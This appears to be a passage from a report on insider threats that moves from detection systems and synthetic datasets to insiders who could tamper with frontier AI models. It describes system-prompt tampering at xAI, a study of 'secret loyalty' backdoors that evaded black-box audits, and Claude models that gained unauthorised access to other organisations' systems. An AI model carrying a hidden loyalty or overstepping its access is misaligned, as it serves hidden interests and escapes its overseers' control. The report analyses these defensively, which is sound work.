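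To test Facade, 15 Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, including unpublished AI research and model weights. More than 100,000 other staff were active in the same data. If analysts had reviewed the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. That would have taken up to 140 reviews over the two weeks, or 35 to 47 for each volunteer found. A company with fewer than 15 active insiders would need more reviews to find each one.

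The result is impressive for so large a company, but the test suited Facade because the volunteers had instructions to stray from their usual work, which is what the system looks for. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday activity, such as a chip designer stealing the designs they work on. The test also assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they reviewed.

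### The CERT synthetic datasets

Few researchers can get a company's real logs, because these contain sensitive information about the business and its staff. Many instead use CERT's synthetic datasets, which simulate records of logins, emails, files, web browsing and portable drives at an imaginary organisation, with scripted insiders added. These datasets are separate from CERT's collection of court cases.

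*Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) gives figures for r6.2, one of the two most widely used versions. The five insiders in r6.2 carried out 194,515 actions, of which 420 were malicious. For one of them, only four of 42,438 actions were malicious.

Detectors often do very well on CERT's data. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites an average F1 score of 0.99 for existing methods on that data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The same methods averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer synthetic dataset.

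One reason is that the simulated staff are too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that CERT generated the staff's harmless activity by random sampling, while real employees change projects, cover for colleagues and behave in ways no simple model would produce. A detector that rarely raises false alarms about simulated staff may therefore raise many about real employees.

The content is unrealistic too. *Chimera* (2025) reports that security experts gave the CERT data an average realism score of 1.78, far below their rating for a dataset recorded from real people. It also describes the CERT text as mostly meaningless combinations of words. The paper introduces ChimeraLog as an alternative, so its criticism may be biased, but Google's researchers also found the CERT data unrealistic.

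Release r6.2 has only five insiders, so finding one more raises the share caught by 20 percentage points. Results from different releases are also hard to compare. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) does not compare its scores with another team's because the two studies used different releases and units of evaluation.

### Language models as detectors

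Language models can read chat messages and emails as well as login records. One method describes each working day as text and trains a model on days from harmless staff. The model then tries to predict the text of a new day, piece by piece:

Score = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each piece of text)

If the model gave every piece a probability of 50%, the score is about 0.7. If it gave every piece 1%, the score is 4.6, and the day goes near the top of the analyst's list.

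*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audited detectors of this kind on CERT's data. The text for each day described what the worker did and also included their profile, such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality. For each of 70 insiders, Angdembay compared days of misuse with the same person's normal days. The score based on all of the text ranked the day of misuse higher 68% of the time, and counting only the parts that described behaviour raised this to 85%.

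The full score therefore partly reflected who the workers were. Pairing a day's behaviour with another worker's profile also made the trained model worse at predicting that behaviour. A real employer using such a detector might keep investigating people just because they differ from their colleagues.

Explanations of the alerts were unreliable too. Researchers can identify patterns inside a model that seem to have caused an alert, then test that explanation by removing the patterns. In 33 of 34 runs, a modest change in how the test's comparison was chosen eliminated at least 58% of the apparent effect or reversed it. An analyst should therefore check the employee's records before relying on such an explanation.

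Flynt tested ten language models on 51 simulated days of company records containing three insiders. Models whose final verdicts were equally accurate differed roughly a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms at the first stage of screening. In one scenario, an attacker phoned an employee and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the employee.

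*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu in which several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. Models that did better in earlier tests get more weight. The researchers, some of whom work for the company, report that the system cut manual log review by about 90%. This figure doesn't show how well the system catches insiders, since discarding 90% of the logs at random would save as much work.

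No public trial seems to have combined real staff, realistic attacks and an outside evaluator. The ADAMS trial came closest. It had government funding and an independent team designed the misconduct, but the developers evaluated their own system. Google also tested its own product. Angdembay audited detectors without promoting one, but used simulated staff. The evidence shows that anomaly detection can find some insiders among thousands of employees, but it isn't good enough to estimate what share of real insiders it would catch.

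### What makes a log useful

A log has to cover administrators, because they can often do the most damage. The NSA's monitoring of administrators still had gaps three years after Snowden's leaks. A log must also connect each action to a person, which means recording who is using a shared account.

Administrators should not be able to alter the log. In the 2005 study, 76% of the saboteurs tried to hide their identity, actions or both. Collins and colleagues describe a software developer who deleted several programs after receiving notice of dismissal, altered the system logs and then reported having trouble logging in. Investigators still traced the access to the developer's internet provider. A second copy of the log, on a system the developer could not reach, would have been more dependable.

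A log will go unread, as the record of Robert Hanssen's searches did, unless somebody has the job of reading it. That person also needs a manageable number of alerts. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company with ten million events a day, where a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts. Analysts would soon ignore them. It is better to send analysts only the highest-ranked cases, and no more than they can examine properly. The analysts should not report to anyone whose activity they review.

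Finally, someone must act on alerts. The administrator who noticed the former consultant probing the network responded but did not close every way in. When an alert suggests that somebody is deleting data, the person reading it needs the authority to suspend access immediately, even at night. For a less urgent alert, a phone call to ask about the work may be enough.

An employer can test its monitoring by asking an administrator to do something harmless that should cause an alert, such as copying a folder of dummy files to a portable drive. If nobody has asked about the copy by the end of the day, the employer can find out whether it is missing from the log, nobody read the alert, or somebody read it and did nothing.

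## Staff who can alter frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Staff at the companies that build them can steal valuable files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, but theft doesn't change the model. Some staff can also alter a model, and everyone who uses it then gets the altered version. If the model still works well, people may have no reason to look for the change.

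*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines a model's integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes, and argues that governments and companies have paid it less attention than theft. The paper distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because companies measure how well their models perform, but a subverted model may do just as well on those measurements.

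### What staff can change

A company first trains a model on a vast collection of text, which sets the model's weights (its learned parameters). It then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples and ratings, a stage called post-training, and tests the result. When the company releases the model, it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It also chooses deployment settings, such as which filters screen the model's answers.

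The table shows who can usually alter each part and who might notice. Most of it is inference from how these systems work.

| Part | Who can usually alter it | Who might notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Researchers who assemble it and contractors who write or rate examples | A data reviewer or an automatic filter | Before training if the examples look suspicious, otherwise perhaps never |
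| Training code | Research engineers | A code reviewer, or colleagues if training goes badly | Hours or days if performance falls, otherwise perhaps never |
| Weights | The few staff who can write to the storage | An automatic comparison with the approved file | Minutes, if the company checks before each use |
| Evaluation results | Staff who run the tests or write them up | Anyone who repeats the tests independently | Whenever somebody repeats them |
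| System prompt | Product engineers | Users | Hours or days |
| Deployment settings | Engineers who run the service | Users if the answers get worse, or staff who check the settings | Minutes for an outage, perhaps months for a missing filter |

Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a crude change to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about somebody replacing the approved weights with an altered set. They propose signing each approved version and checking the signature at every stage of development, much as Google's system checks programs before running them.

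Post-training data is harder to protect. Most of it is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider's access to change it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less thoroughly than text from the public internet.

A missing filter can go unnoticed even when nobody meant any harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the AI company overlooked the missing filters in its first published risk report, in February 2026. It later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The service presumably worked normally throughout, so the contractors had no fault to report.

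### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, twice blamed unapproved changes to the system prompt for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users of the social network X found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, as saying that an employee made the change "because they thought it would help". xAI reversed the change after users complained.

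Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had not asked for confirmation and that code reviewers had missed the change. A reviewer may have approved it without seeing the problem, or it may never have reached a reviewer. xAI would have needed more careful reviewers in the first case and software that blocked unreviewed changes in the second.

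Early on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. X users reported the answers, and by the next day Grok seemed to be working normally. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. It admitted that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

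xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent individual employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports. It did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

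Mandatory review would probably help most, provided the software refuses to load unapproved prompts. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only if the published version is the one in use. A monitoring team can shorten an incident but not prevent it. Two months later, in July, US lawmakers evidently could not tell which checks xAI had put in place, since they asked the company in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

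The same month, xAI itself changed the prompt, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users objected to this change too. The change was not an insider's misuse of access, and review would not have stopped it if the company's leaders wanted it.

A system prompt is the easiest part of a model to inspect and repair, because it is written in ordinary language and the company can restore the previous version. Training can produce the same kind of behaviour as a system prompt, but without a written instruction that users could find.

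### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible beneficiaries. If a company states whom its model favours, the loyalty is not secret, and customers and the public can object to it.

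The paper also mentions Grok 4, a deployed model that looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. A model may therefore favour somebody without any insider having tampered with it, so an auditor who finds favouritism still has to work out what caused it.

A narrow loyalty affects a model's behaviour only in particular circumstances, much as a logic bomb runs only when triggered, but there is no suspicious line of code for a colleague to find. A model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its beneficiary in any situation. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they thought models were not yet capable of this but might soon be.

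Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three small models a narrow loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act. They did so in about 70% of such test conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views and at most 1% where the views would have helped a different politician.

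The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models, without looking inside them. None of their five techniques revealed it when the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which circumstances set it off. When the auditors knew the politician's name instead, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of 30 attempts on one model, and many others still revealed nothing.

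When given both the name and the circumstances, an automated auditor brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 attempts on each model. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts even before the researchers altered it. Auditors therefore need an unaltered model for comparison, and a company that does not know when the tampering began may not have one.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of three sets of training data, in which 12.5%, 6.25% and about 3% of the conversations had been tampered with. In the first set, five of the seven conversations that got the highest concern rating had been tampered with, compared with three of five in the second and one of three in the third.

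The three samples should have contained about 22 tampered conversations and 278 harmless ones. The monitor gave the highest rating to nine of the tampered conversations (41%) and six of the harmless ones (2%). As a rough estimate, if an insider tampered with 500 of a company's million training examples, a monitor with the same rates would flag about 200 of them and 22,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged examples would be tampered ones.

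Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but a company with 22,000 flags could not investigate each one. It would do better to record who supplied each example and look for sources with unusually many flags. The estimate of 22,000 rests on very few conversations, and real training data might produce fewer false alarms. But the tampered examples openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade this kind of check.

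The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, an approach they think may be more effective.

### Why defenders may have the advantage

Misalignment that arises by accident in training can take many forms, but a secret loyalty has to favour somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a foothold. They can list the people and governments most likely to want a loyal model and test for each one. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of beneficiary and circumstance:

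Test conversations = possible beneficiaries × possible circumstances × conversations per combination

Testing 50 beneficiaries in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive for even a moderately broad list. A frontier company could probably afford 100,000 conversations, but it could not be sure its list included the right circumstance. If 1% of the harmless combinations looked suspicious by chance, it would also have about 50 false leads to examine.

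Other reasons for optimism rest on arguments rather than experimental results. An insider at one company probably could not also tamper with a rival's model, so a government could give the same task to models from several companies and investigate any disagreements. Insiders who used AI agents to tamper with a model would have to give them instructions, which the company could log. Once a company has traced tampering to an employee, it can remove that person's access before training a replacement model.

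Most of these advantages depend on honest people controlling the audit. An executive who wanted a model loyal to them could leave their own name off the list of possible beneficiaries.

### Anthropic's promises and practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published security plans and later reports of what it did, so some of the plans can be compared with the reports. In October 2024 it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to model weights, make code review compulsory, run a formal insider threat programme and store security logs centrally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described these plans as non-binding.

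By May 2025, Anthropic had some controls in place to protect its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists two-party approval for access to the weights among more than 100 security controls. (ASL-3 is the third of the company's AI safety levels.) Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This makes theft harder because the weights are a very large file, but it would not stop somebody from altering them in place.

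On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Its policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard still covered what Anthropic called "basic insider risk". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes whether the company was meeting its own requirements.

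The next table compares its more recent plans with what it has reported doing.

| Control | Promise | Reported use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for signs of misconduct by staff or AI models | A goal for January 1, 2027 | AI already monitors the work of agents inside the company |
| A check that answers come from a particular set of weights | A prototype by September 30, 2026 | The prototype runs on the live service |
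| Signing of all internal traffic to and from models | Developed as part of the prototype | In use, and has caught one harmless fault |
| A check of sampled post-training data against the company's published principles | A goal for October 1, 2026 | Ran, found nothing new, and is no longer routine |
| Restrictions on all staff, including the chief executive | A recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone | None reported |

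The signing is the best evidence of a working control because it exposed a real, though harmless, fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company wants to tie answers to specific weights because attackers might modify a model after training.

The training-data check is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may mean the data was clean, or that none of the reviews could recognise the problem. Anthropic could test this by having one team add harmless marked examples and counting how many the reviewers caught.

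Central records will help only if they cover everyone with access, including suppliers' staff. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, and the access had stayed open for several weeks. The contractors are not known to have altered any model.

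### Security levels and laws

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The levels concern theft, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has drawn up an equivalent framework for integrity.

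Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for companies whose AI can automate AI research. It also recommends that these companies make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic previously built its recommendations around its own fixed safety levels. An argument can adapt to new threats more easily than a checklist, but Anthropic concedes that people may disagree about whether a given argument is good enough.

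California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar publication rules. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Under either law, a company can report an unauthorised change only if it has detected it.

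*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary. The standards would be more useful against insiders if they let auditors compare a company's approvals with its logs, but it is too early to know whether they will.

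### Controls that carry over well

Most staff at an AI company never need to change a finished model's weights. The company can therefore require the few who do to get a second person's approval for each change, and enforce the rule in software, without slowing down everyone else. It also needs an accurate list of those few people, which the NSA lacked for its administrators.

Training code is harder to control because researchers change it constantly during experiments, which is why Google makes exceptions to its code checks. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt small experiments but require review for any training run whose result will reach customers or help build another model. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and no one seems to have published a test of it.

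Version records and protected copies also work well for AI models, because data, code and weights are files that the company can store where the people who work on them cannot edit them. However, a signature proves only that a file is the one the company approved. If an insider tampered with the training data before approval, the altered model will still pass the signature check. The company also cannot recall weights that outsiders have already downloaded.

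The rules for dismissals apply with one addition. Besides closing accounts, the company should stop any training jobs and AI agents still running on the departing employee's authority.

Reports from colleagues may be especially valuable, because a colleague may be the only person to notice that somebody asked for an odd change. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had added more channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

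### Controls that carry over badly

Insider sabotage has usually been discovered because something broke, but a subverted model may keep working, so the company has to test for tampering on a schedule. People outside the training team should run the tests and keep some of them secret from that team. Otherwise an insider could prepare the model for the tests or alter the results.

Approvers may also be unable to judge what they approve. Suppose an approver reads 200 randomly chosen examples from a set of a million, of which 500 are altered. The chance of seeing any altered example is about 10% (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), and the approver would still have to recognise it. An approver can more realistically check who supplied the data, why the model needs it, and whether the file is the one that the automatic filters examined. These checks would not expose a careful insider with a plausible reason for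 supplying the data, but they would force the insider to state that reason on the record.

Executives are the hardest staff to control. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Peter Williams, who supervised the inquiry into his own thefts at Trenchant, had two of these advantages. A company could require approval from someone the executive cannot fire, and could also send copies of the logs to the board or an outside auditor. These proposals are inferred from older cases, and no public case seems to show such a control stopping the head of an AI company.

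AI agents now hold much of the access that these controls are meant to limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of their activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that most insider risk rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover agents. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Least privilege and logging apply to agents as much as to people,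 and each log entry should also identify the person who gave the agent its task. A two-person rule is less reliable if one copy of a model approves another's work, because both copies probably have the same flaws. For changes to training data or weights, it would be safer to require approval from a person who understands the work, with a different company's model as an additional check.
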